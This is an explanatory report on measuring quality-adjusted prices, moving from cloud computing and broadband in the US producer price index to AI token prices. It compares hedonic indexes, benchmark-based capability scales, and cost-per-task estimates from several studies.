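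Only Amazon published a performance rating for its machines, and independent benchmarks covered too few of the processors that cloud providers use, so Sawyer and O'Bryan had to rely on chip specifications for Microsoft and Google. Because several customers can share a chip, Sawyer and O'Bryan assigned each virtual machine its share of the chip's cache (fast memory on the chip) and power. For instance, a virtual machine with two of a chip's ten threads gets a fifth of the chip's 8 megabytes of cache, or 1.6 megabytes. They did not divide clock speed, because every thread runs at the full speed.

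They tested this substitute on Amazon, where they could compare it with the ECU. They ran the specification models twice, with either the chip's base clock speed or its higher "turbo" speed as a candidate variable. Chaining the quarterly estimates gives these changes over the two years:

| Provider | Measure of the processor | Change over two years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ECU rating | +3.8% | +1.9% |
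| Amazon | Specifications, base speed | +3.6% | +1.8% |
| Amazon | Specifications, turbo speed | +4.2% | +2.1% |
| Microsoft | Specifications, base speed | +3.1% | +1.5% |
| Microsoft | Specifications, turbo speed | +8.3% | +4.1% |
| Google | Specifications, either speed | About 0 | About 0 |

For Amazon, the choice of measure hardly affects the result. *Time-Dummy Hedonics for U.S. PPI Cloud Computing* (O'Bryan and Sawyer, 2021) presents this agreement as support for using specifications where no rating exists. The test is limited because Amazon's index moved in only two of the eight quarters. The estimates range from −0.030 to −0.042 in logs in the first of these quarters and from 0.067 to 0.083 in the second. None of the estimates differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

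The results for Microsoft are less reassuring. Sawyer and O'Bryan see no major difference between the two versions of the model, but for the last quarter of 2018 the one using base speed shows prices rising 0.5% and the one using turbo speed shows them rising 4.5%. There is no performance rating to show which is closer to the true change.

The table shows no falls, which is surprising given Amazon's record up to 2016. Amazon never changed the price of a continuing machine in these two years, so its index depends entirely on machines that entered or left. The number of listings in the sample rose from 88 to 118 in late 2018. If none of the old ones left, the estimated rise of 0.067 in log terms, or 6.9%, means that the 30 new listings cost about 30% more than the regression would predict from the prices of existing machines. Amazon may have charged that much extra, but the gap could also come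 from advantages that the regression leaves out, such as a faster network connection, in which case the 6.9% rise is partly an error.

Two years is too short a period to establish a trend in cloud prices. Byrne and colleagues' index for Amazon's virtual machines stayed flat from the first quarter of 2014 to the last quarter of 2015, just after its largest fall.

The coefficients are unstable. In the first regression for Amazon, they were −1.61 on the number of virtual processors and 1.93 on the ECU rating. By 2019 they were 1.31 and −0.79. The two measures usually rise together, and the sum of their coefficients changed much less, from 0.32 to 0.52. If BLS used the ECU coefficient alone, it would count an M5 with a 14% higher rating as a price fall of 5.6% with the early 2018 coefficient and as a rise of 6.8% with the late 2018 one.

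By 2021, Amazon had stopped publishing ECU ratings, its own measure of performance. The model that used these ratings had served as the check on the other models, but researchers can no longer estimate it for new machines.

### What the PPI uses

The PPI used none of these models when Sawyer and O'Bryan wrote in February 2023. The last clear BLS statement dates from then, so the PPI probably still doesn't use any of them in 2026. When one cloud service replaces another, the PPI links in the new one with an imputed price change. If the prices of similar services stay the same, replacing a machine with a better one at the same price has no effect on the index. The index is also part of BEA's new consumer software deflator.

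*Price and Volume Measurement of Goods and Services* (2020), a discussion paper from the international Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, recommends hedonic price indexes for cloud computing because its services have so many attributes.

One obstacle is that the PPI should follow what providers actually receive, and large customers often negotiate a flat monthly fee for their expected use. Their actual use varies so much that the same fee buys a different amount of computing nearly every month. Sawyer and O'Bryan avoided this problem by using public hourly prices. If BLS adopted a model based on public prices, it would move the prices in its sample by the model's estimate, but large customers' discounted prices might not change in line with public ones. BLS could instead run the regression on the confidential prices that companies report, and Sawyer and O'Bryan expect the choice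 of model to depend on what those reports contain.

### Why broadband was easier

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had already introduced a hedonic model into the PPI for internet access, starting with the December 2016 figures, released in January 2017 (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Internet Access Indexes*). Internet providers often replace a broadband plan with a faster one and cannot tell BLS what the extra speed is worth. BLS estimates that value from a double-log regression of price on download speed, with variables for the company and for whether the customer is a household or a business.

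In the 2016 regression, the coefficient on download speed was 0.3075, so doubling the speed raised the price by about 24%. If a provider doubles the speed of a plan and keeps the price the same, the quality-adjusted price falls by 19%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) can adjust the price of a broadband plan with a single coefficient because speed is nearly the only feature that changes. Upload speed also improves, but it follows download speed so closely that one variable can stand for both. The companies in the PPI sample already report the prices and speeds that the regression requires. A new generation of virtual machines may change the processor, memory and storage together, which would make it hard to know which coefficients to apply. The BLS paper *Hedonic price adjustment techniques* gives this difference as the reason for preferring time dummies for cloud services and single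 coefficients for broadband.

Broadband is simpler to model, but the estimates are not very precise. The 2016 coefficient had a standard error of 0.098, so doubling the speed could plausibly have raised the price by anywhere from 8% to 41%. BLS re-estimates the model every year, and by 2020 the coefficient had dropped to 0.237, meaning that a given percentage increase in speed added a smaller percentage to the price. BLS attributes the decline to the falling price of a megabit, but in a double-log model that price can fall while the coefficient stays the same, as happened with mainframe speed in the IBM study.

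The PPI for internet access fell by 2.7% between 2010 and 2016 and by 5.6% from the hedonic model's introduction to 2020. BLS cautions that nobody can tell how the index would have moved without the model. The CPI for internet services offers a cleaner comparison, because BLS recalculated it without the hedonic adjustments introduced in January 2019. The official index rose 1.8% that year, and the recalculated index rose 2.8%.

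## Building a quality-adjusted index of AI token prices

Companies that sell AI models to software developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. A customer's program sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the customer pays more per token for the text the model writes than for the text the program sends. The token has changed little as a unit from year to year, but the quality of what models write has improved greatly.

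New AI models usually launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and sellers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale. Under the same conditions, the PPI for microprocessors missed quality improvements. Zhu built a hedonic index to measure the improvements in AI models that a matched-model index misses, and released the data and code.

### Collecting the prices

The data consist of 21,024 monthly posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, from February 2024 to August 2026. Most past prices come from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Many of these pages displayed their prices only in a live browser, but the archived copies still contained the underlying data. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand and found no errors, but none of the 40 came from the archive, which supplied every month except the last.

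Zhu combines each model's input and output prices in a ratio of three input tokens to one output token. A model that charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a blended price of (3 × $2 + $10) ÷ 4, or $4 per million tokens. The right ratio depends on the use. A program that summarises long contracts sends the model far more text than it gets back, while one that drafts stories does the reverse. The ratio has only a moderate effect on the index, which falls by 0.44 a year in logs with equal amounts of input and output and by 0.57 with ten times as much input as output.

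All the prices are list prices. Large customers negotiate discounts, and many sellers charge less for text the model has recently processed or for work that can wait a few hours. There is no public record of these discounts, but if they grew, the prices customers paid fell faster than the index, and if they shrank, more slowly. A model can also have several list prices at once. One model in the sample had three at its release, including a launch discount and resellers' prices, so Zhu follows a single sales channel for each provider.

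### Putting every model on one scale

A hedonic regression also needs a measure of quality. Benchmark scores are the obvious candidates for AI models, but no benchmark covers every model. Developers stop reporting a test once most new models do well on it, and few old models have scores on the harder tests that replace it. Zhu therefore combines 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability estimate for each of 782 models, using a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who took different exams.

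For a model with capability θ and a score s, written as a proportion, the equation is

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error.

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The left side is the log of the odds of a correct answer. To fix the scale, Zhu sets a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Apart from error, a model that gets half of those questions right has a capability of 0, one that gets 73% right has 1, and one that gets 88% right has 2.

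Ten benchmarks, called anchors, connect the older models to the newer ones. An old model may have scores only on early tests and a new one only on recent tests. The two can still be compared if other models have scores on both an early and a recent test, because those scores indicate how the tests differ in difficulty. An anchor needs at least ten scores from models released on each side of 1 July 2024, and enough variation among the newer models' scores. Zhu first estimates the difficulty and sharpness of the anchors alone, then holds these values fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the link between generations, but any fault in an anchor affects the whole scale.

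The link is also weaker than the total of 4,605 scores suggests. Five of the ten anchor benchmarks cover only ten or eleven models, and the minimum is ten. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

### Thirteen months at a time

The capability estimates cover 500 of the priced models. Zhu runs a time-dummy regression of these models' log prices on capability and month effects in rolling 13-month windows. Each window gives the price change between its last two months. The first window, from February 2024 to February 2025, gives the change from January to February 2025, and Zhu links 18 of these monthly changes to extend the index to July 2026.

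A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 120% more in the first window and about 55% more in the last.

Zhu registered the hedonic method publicly before estimating anything, which makes it harder to choose a specification for its result. By this method, quality-adjusted prices fell at an annual log rate of 0.51 from January 2025 to July 2026, or about 40% a year. The 95% confidence interval is 0.11 to 0.89, or 10% to 59% a year. Two matched-model indexes of the same prices, one of them a Jevons index, each fell at an annual log rate of 0.07, or 7% a year. Starting from 100, the hedonic index ends at about 47 and the matched-model indexes at about 90.

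The average posted price of the models on sale rose over these 18 months. The identity that splits a time-dummy index into price and quality gives an annual price term of +0.07 and an annual quality term of −0.58. The entire measured decline comes from the value the regressions place on a 1.46-standard-deviation rise in average capability, so the result is no more reliable than the capability scale.

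### Three months and a handful of models

More than 60% of the net decline came in three months.

| Month | Change in log index | Share of the total fall | Models that contributed most to the month's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | 20% | DeepSeek-R1 (34%), o3-mini (13%) |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | 14% | GPT-4.1 nano (66%), GPT-4.1 mini (33%) |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | 29% | GPT-5 nano (43%), GPT-5 mini (21%) |

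Models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002 in any of these months. The changes came from new models, and five of the six in the table are small, cheap versions of a developer's larger ones. They were much more capable than the regression would have predicted from their prices. Some appear in the data a month after their launch. A matched-model index never captures these changes, because the new models' prices hardly moved afterwards.

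The estimated index stopped falling at the end of 2025, but the data are too imprecise to establish that prices stopped falling. The monthly log changes add up to −0.81 from February to December 2025 and +0.05 from January to July 2026. The interval for the 2026 total runs from −0.19 to +0.28, which allows for anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. AI models kept improving in 2026, so a flat index would mean that buyers paid roughly the going rate for the improvement.

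With so few large steps, the annual rate depends on where the window starts. Starting in February 2025, after the first step, lowers it from 0.51 to 0.43. A single regression over the longer period from February 2024 to July 2026 gives a fall of only 0.26 a year, with an interval that includes zero, while the matched-model index falls by 0.15. The sevenfold gap between the methods is therefore specific to these 18 months and shouldn't be used to forecast later months.

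### The month left out

The data continue to August 2026, and Zhu's first version, published that month, included August and reported an annual fall of 0.73. Applying this higher rate to 19 months instead of 18 implies that the index fell by about 0.39 in logs, or 32%, in August alone, more than in any other month.

August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The live pages included many models that the archive had missed, and each listing's label depended on its source. As a result, 286 of July's 295 listings appeared to leave the market, and 233 of August's 242 appeared to be new. Among the 203 models priced in both months under any label, the median price change was zero. Most of the 32% change evidently came from changes in the data rather than in prices, so the November version ends in July.

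Zhu dropped August after seeing its result, overruling a rule set beforehand that would have kept it. Such a change is usually suspect, but this one made the headline figure less striking, the reason for it is easy to check, and the paper still reports the rate with August included. The mistake could easily recur in any index that relies on scraped prices. Counting the listings that appear to enter and leave each month would catch it.

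### Error in measured capability

Capability scores are estimates, unlike the processor speeds in earlier hedonic studies, which came from manufacturers' specifications. Some of these estimates are imprecise: the median standard error is 0.135, but the largest is 3.3. Large errors usually occur when a model has scores on very few benchmarks.

Random error in a characteristic normally makes its coefficient too small. If two models with identical capability get different estimates by chance, the data contain a difference in measured capability with no matching difference in price, which lowers the estimated effect of capability on price. A smaller coefficient puts a lower value on improvements in models over time, so the index falls more slowly.

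Zhu handles the error in three ways. The first, plausible values, was the pre-specified method. It draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range its scores allow, calculates the index with each set and combines the results. Because the draws ignore price, the noise they add shrinks the coefficient to about 61% of its value without them. The second method treats the best estimate for each model as exact. The third, regression calibration, moves each estimate towards the average for models that first appeared in the same month, and moves uncertain estimates further. With Zhu's figures, an estimate with the median standard error moves about 6% of the way to the average, while one with a standard error of 1 moves 78%.

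| Treatment of error | Annual fall in logs, all ten anchors | Annual fall in logs, without six flagged anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (pre-specified) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates, treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The central estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89, or price falls of 29% to 59% a year. (The upper end coincidentally equals the upper limit of the interval for the pre-specified index.) Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right. The pre-specified treatment is known to understate how fast prices fall, so its estimate of 0.51 with all ten anchors is probably too low.

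Regression calibration, which seems a natural compromise, lowers the median coefficient from 1.00 to 0.82. If its assumptions held, it would undo the effect of random error and give a larger coefficient than the uncorrected estimates. One possible reason for the drop is that the models with few scores are mostly weak and cheap. Moving their scores towards the average would make cheap models look more capable than they are, and so make capability look less valuable. Zhu's data fit this explanation, since the standard errors are largest for the least capable models.

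### Contaminated and saturated benchmarks

The last column of the table comes from an audit of the anchors. Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet, and from there in the text that developers use to train new models. A model trained on the questions can score higher without being more capable, a problem called contamination. If newer models were trained on more of the questions than older ones, the capability scale exaggerates progress, and a price index based on it falls too fast.

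Zhu looked for benchmarks on which models from different release years got different scores despite having the same overall capability. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed such differences: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a change in what developers train their models to do. For instance, if recent models have improved more at mathematics than at general knowledge, they will score higher on a mathematics test than older models of the same overall capability, even if none has seen the questions.

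A better test compares models released before a benchmark was published, which could not have been trained on it, with later ones. Seven of the ten anchors are so old that almost no model in the data predates them. The appendix shows that the other three all failed this test: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming; METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete; and a set of mock problems for a mathematics competition. All three remain in the scale when Zhu removes the six anchors flagged by the other test. Only one of the ten, a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH Level 5, has no flag from either test. The estimates without the six therefore show how much the result depends on those benchmarks, but they don't show what the index would be without any suspect benchmarks.

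Benchmarks can also understate progress, because scores have little room to rise once the best models get nearly everything right. Zhu calls a benchmark saturated when at least half of the top tenth of models score within five percentage points of the maximum. By that definition, three of the anchors are saturated: HellaSwag since 2023, MATH Level 5 since 2025 and the mock competition problems since 2026.

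Saturation also makes the measured gaps between models unreliable, even before scores stop showing progress. On the log-odds scale, going from 95% to 98% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 73%. On a test of 200 questions, the first gain takes 6 more correct answers and the second takes 46. A few ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key can therefore greatly change the measured gap between two leading models.

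### Why the distances between models matter

Removing the six flagged anchors barely changes the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the estimates with and without them is 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the annual fall in the index shrinks from 0.75 to 0.35 under regression calibration, and from 0.89 to 0.38 when best estimates are treated as exact. Under the plausible-values method it shrinks only from 0.51 to 0.34, a change well within the margin of error.

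Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens, model B costs $2, and a new model C then enters at $2. Three capability scales all rank C above B and B above A, but they space the models differently. On each scale, a semi-log line through A and B gives the predicted price of C.

| Capabilities of A, B and C | Predicted price of C | Quality-adjusted price change for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | $4.00 | 50% fall |
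| 0, 1 and 1.2 | $2.30 | 13% fall |
| −1, 1 and 2 | $2.83 | 29% fall |

On the first scale, one unit of capability doubles the price, so C would have cost $4. On the second, C is only slightly better than B. On the third, C is one unit better than B, as on the first, but A is further behind B. Doubling the price therefore takes two units, so C's extra unit adds less to its price.

Zhu's result resembles the third case. Without the six anchors, the rise in average capability hardly changes (from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations with best estimates), but the median coefficient on capability drops from 1.00 to 0.48. Quality-adjusted prices therefore fall more slowly because the estimated price difference between models of different capability is smaller. The simple account of contamination would instead attribute the slower fall to the removal of an exaggerated rise in capability.

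The number of anchors doesn't explain the difference. A stricter rule, requiring 20 models on each side of July 2024 instead of ten, also leaves four anchors, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU. Under plausible values, it gives a fall of 0.48, almost the same as with all ten anchors.

Developers of AI benchmarks often defend them by showing that they rank models in the same order as other benchmarks. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Such agreement is good evidence for someone choosing the best model, but it does very little to validate a price index, because two scales can rank models identically and still imply price falls as different as 13% and 50%. An agency that adopted this method would need to publish its anchors and show how the index changes when each one is removed.

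### Weighting by use

Zhu's indexes weight every listing equally, regardless of use, because no public source gives spending by model for the whole period. A GPT-5 nano listing therefore counts as much as one for a model with a hundred times its revenue. This matters because small models account for so much of the fall in the indexes.

Zhu could calculate a weighted version for 2025, covering 56 models, from OpenRouter's usage figures. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers.

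| 56 models in 2025, annual change in logs | Unweighted | Weighted by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic index | −1.94 | −3.07 |
| Matched-model index | +0.24 | +0.18 |

Weighting by token share makes the hedonic index fall faster, at 95% a year instead of 86%. But the subset is clearly unusual, since even its unweighted index falls about twice as fast as the main index did in 2025. Index formulas also call for spending shares rather than token shares. If customers buy equal numbers of tokens from a $10 model and a $1 model, token weights count the two models equally even though customers spend ten times as much on the first. Spending weights would give expensive models more influence and might reduce or reverse the effect of weighting.

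The index covers only text and code sold through APIs. It excludes image, audio and video models, and the monthly subscriptions through which most individuals pay for AI. It measures the price per token, and Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task fell.

### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had an index of AI prices before Zhu did, and it also covers image and sound models. In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) reported that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by about 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall to the 22 months from March 2023 to January 2025, which gives an average log decline of about 0.88 a year.

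A narrower index, covering only models that take in text and produce text, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. That is a fall of roughly 50% a year, or about 0.7 a year in logs. Over the same period, the number of text models on sale rose from 22 to 453, and the number of developers from 9 to 47.

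The underlying database contains list prices from the websites of 51 cloud providers. *AIKoD data*, an OECD note on the database's methods, describes the same three-to-one blend of input and output prices that Zhu uses. The OECD measures quality as a weighted average of benchmark results and ratings from people who compare models' answers. The benchmarks include MMLU and GPQA, so this measure may share some of the contamination that Zhu suspects. The policy brief gives neither a confidence interval nor a version without the suspect tests.

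The index also depends on which providers offer a model, because the model's price is the average across them. Suppose a developer charges $4 for an open model and a new reseller offers it for $2. The average drops to $3, a 25% fall, although nobody has cut a price. Buyers who can switch to the reseller do benefit. But if an expensive third seller then joined, the average would rise even though a buyer already using the cheaper seller would still pay $2.

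The other detail concerns reasoning models, which write intermediate steps that the customer pays for but does not see. The OECD multiplies the output price by a coefficient that it defines as the number of tokens in the final answer divided by the total number of output tokens. If a model writes three hidden tokens for each visible one, the coefficient is 0.25. With an input price of $2 and an output price of $10, this lowers the blended price from $4 to $2.13. The adjustment should raise the price, because hidden tokens make a visible answer more expensive. Multiplying the output price by 4 would give a blended price of $11.50. The error may be only in the OECD's note, but if the index uses the formula as written, it has fallen too fast since reasoning models became common.

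### Dividing the price by a capability score

In a preliminary draft of *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) reject hedonic regression for AI. They argue that the method suits products whose measurable features improve gradually, while AI often improves in jumps that no fixed list of features can describe. Their proof-of-concept index divides each new model's price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

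The four economists collected the launch prices of 21 leading models from March 2023 to March 2026, weighted input and output prices equally, and fitted a trend line. They gave full weight to 13 models they considered mainstream and a quarter of that weight to six that launched at premium prices, and left out the other two. The unadjusted token price falls by 24.5% a year, with an interval from a 46% fall to a 6% rise. After dividing by capability, the fall is 38.5% a year, with an interval from 14% to 56%. *Our AI work* (Haskel, 2026), a web page by one of the four economists, puts the quality-adjusted fall at 30%.

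Dividing price by a capability score makes the result depend on where the scale puts zero, and the Epoch scale has no natural zero. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gain of 15%. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the distances between models the same, but the gain, now from 30 to 50, would be 67%, and the fall in the adjusted price would be far larger. Zhu's index would stay the same, because its regression uses only differences in capability and estimates what each unit is worth.

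The numbers in the draft also need checking. The ratio of adjusted to unadjusted prices in its appendix implies that GPT-5 scores about 30% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scale the draft describes puts the difference at 15%. If the appendix overstates capability gains in general, the adjusted index falls too fast. The appendix also dates GPT-5 to January 2026, although Zhu's data include its two smaller versions in September 2025. The trend is based on only 19 models, so errors like these can matter.

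Bontadini and colleagues left out two models, including DeepSeek-R1, which they regard as a new company's deliberate attempt to enter the market at a low price. DeepSeek-R1 contributed most to the first big step in Zhu's index. A seller's motive is a weak reason to exclude a price that customers could pay, and prices in this market fell mainly through entry at low prices.

| Index | Period | Annual fall in logs | Annual fall |
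|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, pre-specified | January 2025 to July 2026 | 0.51 | 40% |
| OECD, text models | January 2024 to April 2026 | About 0.7 | About 50% |
| André and colleagues, all types of model | March 2023 to January 2025 | 0.88 | 58% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | March 2023 to March 2026 | 0.49 | 38.5% |

The close agreement between the first and last rows is mostly a coincidence. In Bontadini and colleagues' trend, more than half of the fall comes from lower posted prices, whereas posted prices rose slightly in Zhu's data. Much of this difference comes from the periods covered. Among the mainstream models in the draft, the adjusted index fell from 100 in March 2023 to about 13 in October 2024. It then moved between 7 and 13 during 2025, and the last model, from March 2026, is at 25. The 38.5% annual decline is therefore an average of a very steep early fall and little or no fall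 since.

The two datasets give different results for 2025, when the small models that lowered Zhu's index were not in the draft's sample of leading models. Neither shows a fall in quality-adjusted prices in early 2026. However, the draft has only three mainstream models for those months, and the last is a high-priced "Pro" version of GPT-5.4, much like the GPT-5.2 Pro that the draft excludes as an outlier.

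## Choosing between price per token, per performance level and per completed task

Zhu's index and the OECD's both price tokens, but a law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts wants summaries. The firm could track the price of a token, of using a model good enough for the work, or of a finished summary, and these prices can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the firm uses model A in year 1. In year 2, two models come out: B, which is better than A, and C, a small model that does the work about as well as A.

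| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Correct results | Cost per task | Cost per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | $10 | 2,000 | 50% | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| B, year 2 | $5 | 6,000 | 90% | 3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| C, year 2 | $1 | 2,000 | 50% | 0.2 cents | 0.4 cents |

If the firm moves from A to B, the price per token halves but the number of tokens per task triples, so each task costs 50% more (in logs, −0.69 + 1.10 = 0.41). But each correct result costs 17% less, because B makes fewer mistakes. A firm that was content with A can switch to C and pay 90% less for the same standard of work.

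*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the measure in the last column, the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. This measure assumes that the firm can spot a wrong answer at no cost and try again. If checking each summary takes $1 of an employee's time, a correct summary costs $2.04 with A and $1.14 with B, a fall of 44%, and token prices have little effect on the total.

### Tokens

Price per token is practical to collect because sellers post it and bill by it. A price collector can record it without running the model or judging its answers.

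Without a quality adjustment, token prices have fallen fairly slowly by the standards of this market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted trends to 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices fell at an annual log rate of 0.63 for economy models, 0.45 for mid-range models and 0.19 for flagships, though the flagship trend explained only 3% of the variation. These rates are hard to interpret because Du defines the tiers partly by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough belongs in a lower tier. Du also applies the definition inconsistently, classing GPT-4 as mid-range at $30 per million input tokens although the stated limit for that tier is $5.

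A larger problem is that models need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including competition mathematics and programming. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more over all the tasks, so it must have used about seven times as many tokens, weighted by price (1.38 ÷ 0.20 = 6.9).

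A token price adjusted for capability can still mismeasure the price of a completed task. Zhu's hedonic regression holds a model's capability constant but not the number of tokens it writes. If a new model scores higher only because it writes three times as much before answering, the regression adjusts for the higher score but not for the extra tokens, so the index falls too fast. If new models reach the same score with fewer tokens, the index falls too slowly.

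### The cheapest model that is good enough

Most research on AI prices fixes a level of performance and tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. In an early example from 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the price of equivalent performance was falling about tenfold a year.

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, tracked the price of reaching fixed performance thresholds on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and people's preferences between chatbots. For each threshold, such as GPT-4's score on a science test, they recorded each new lowest price per token among the models that met it and fitted a trend. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the threshold.

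The extreme estimates are based on few models. The 900-fold annual decline appears to come from four models released over seven months in 2024. In that time, the lowest price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The annual rate assumes that prices would have kept falling at that pace for a full year.

Their best-known figure, a 40-fold annual fall in the price of matching GPT-4's score on the same test, also depends on the fitted trend. The actual price fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. The threshold was also low, since GPT-4 scored 33% and random guessing among four possible answers should score about 25%.

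Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, held the score constant but measured the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest prices available at the time, so a model that uses more tokens costs more at the same token price. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a programming test) and a set of mock mathematics competition problems. They excluded any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, then regressed the log of cost on the score and the date.

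The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimate for programming is much less certain than the others because it comes from only 19 models, compared with 93 for GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than those of Cottier and colleagues: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they leave out the market's first years, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

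They also found that the cost of running the best models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because those models were larger and produced more output. The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall at the same time, just as B costs more per task than A while C costs far less. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

### The cost of a completed task

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report from Epoch AI, also fixed a score and priced the work done to reach it. For each score, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

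Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the report and give an example. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than is typical.

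The cost fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics problems and 7 to 10 a year for game puzzles. The decline was not always steady. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the cost on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

These are costs per benchmark question, whether or not the model answers correctly. At a fixed score, the cost per correct answer falls at the same rate. A more important limitation is that multiple-choice questions are much simpler than most tasks people pay for. An agent that repairs a program may need many rounds of work, and someone has to review the result.

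Zhu's estimates of the price per task show no clear decline. For each model, Zhu multiplied the posted price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tests, then ran the same kind of hedonic regression as for the price per token.

| Zhu's per-task series | Period | Annual change in logs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
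| Seven-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The three central estimates differ on whether the price rose or fell, and all the intervals include zero. Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version but withdrew it in the November version.

The main weakness is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to all earlier months. If a developer changed how many tokens a model generates, the series doesn't reflect the change. Models that left the market before that summer presumably have no count, so the sample may include only surviving models, like the surviving personal computers in Pakes's matched-model indexes.

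These results do not contradict the 13-fold annual fall. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's data also start two years later and measure the whole market instead of its cheapest models.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts the estimates to annual log rates. If a price falls to one-fifth of its level in a year, its log falls by ln 5, or 1.61.

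| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper per year | Annual fall in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Tokens from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Du | Tokens, by market tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4 to 2.4 | **0.34 to 0.89** |
| Zhu, cheapest model | Tokens above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 and 2.3 | 0.46 and 0.84 |
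| Appenzeller | Tokens at equivalent performance | Up to 2024 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Tokens at a fixed score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 | 2.20 to 6.80 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 | 1.61 to 2.30 |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 | 2.56 |
| Zhu, per task | A set of tests at constant capability | Parts of April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established | Between a fall of 0.48 and a rise of 0.79 |

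One cheap new model can reduce the lowest price far more than the average price. Suppose ten equally capable models cost $10 each and an eleventh, just as good, enters at $1. The lowest price falls by 90%, but an unweighted hedonic index falls by only 19%, because ten of the eleven prices have not changed.

Which figure better describes what buyers pay depends on how many of them switch models. According to Zhu, a 2025 study by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues drew on usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure and found that prices varied widely among models of comparable capability. These differences would be unlikely to last if every buyer chose the cheapest model with an adequate score. Some buyers probably pay more for speed or reliability, or because switching would require retesting their own software.

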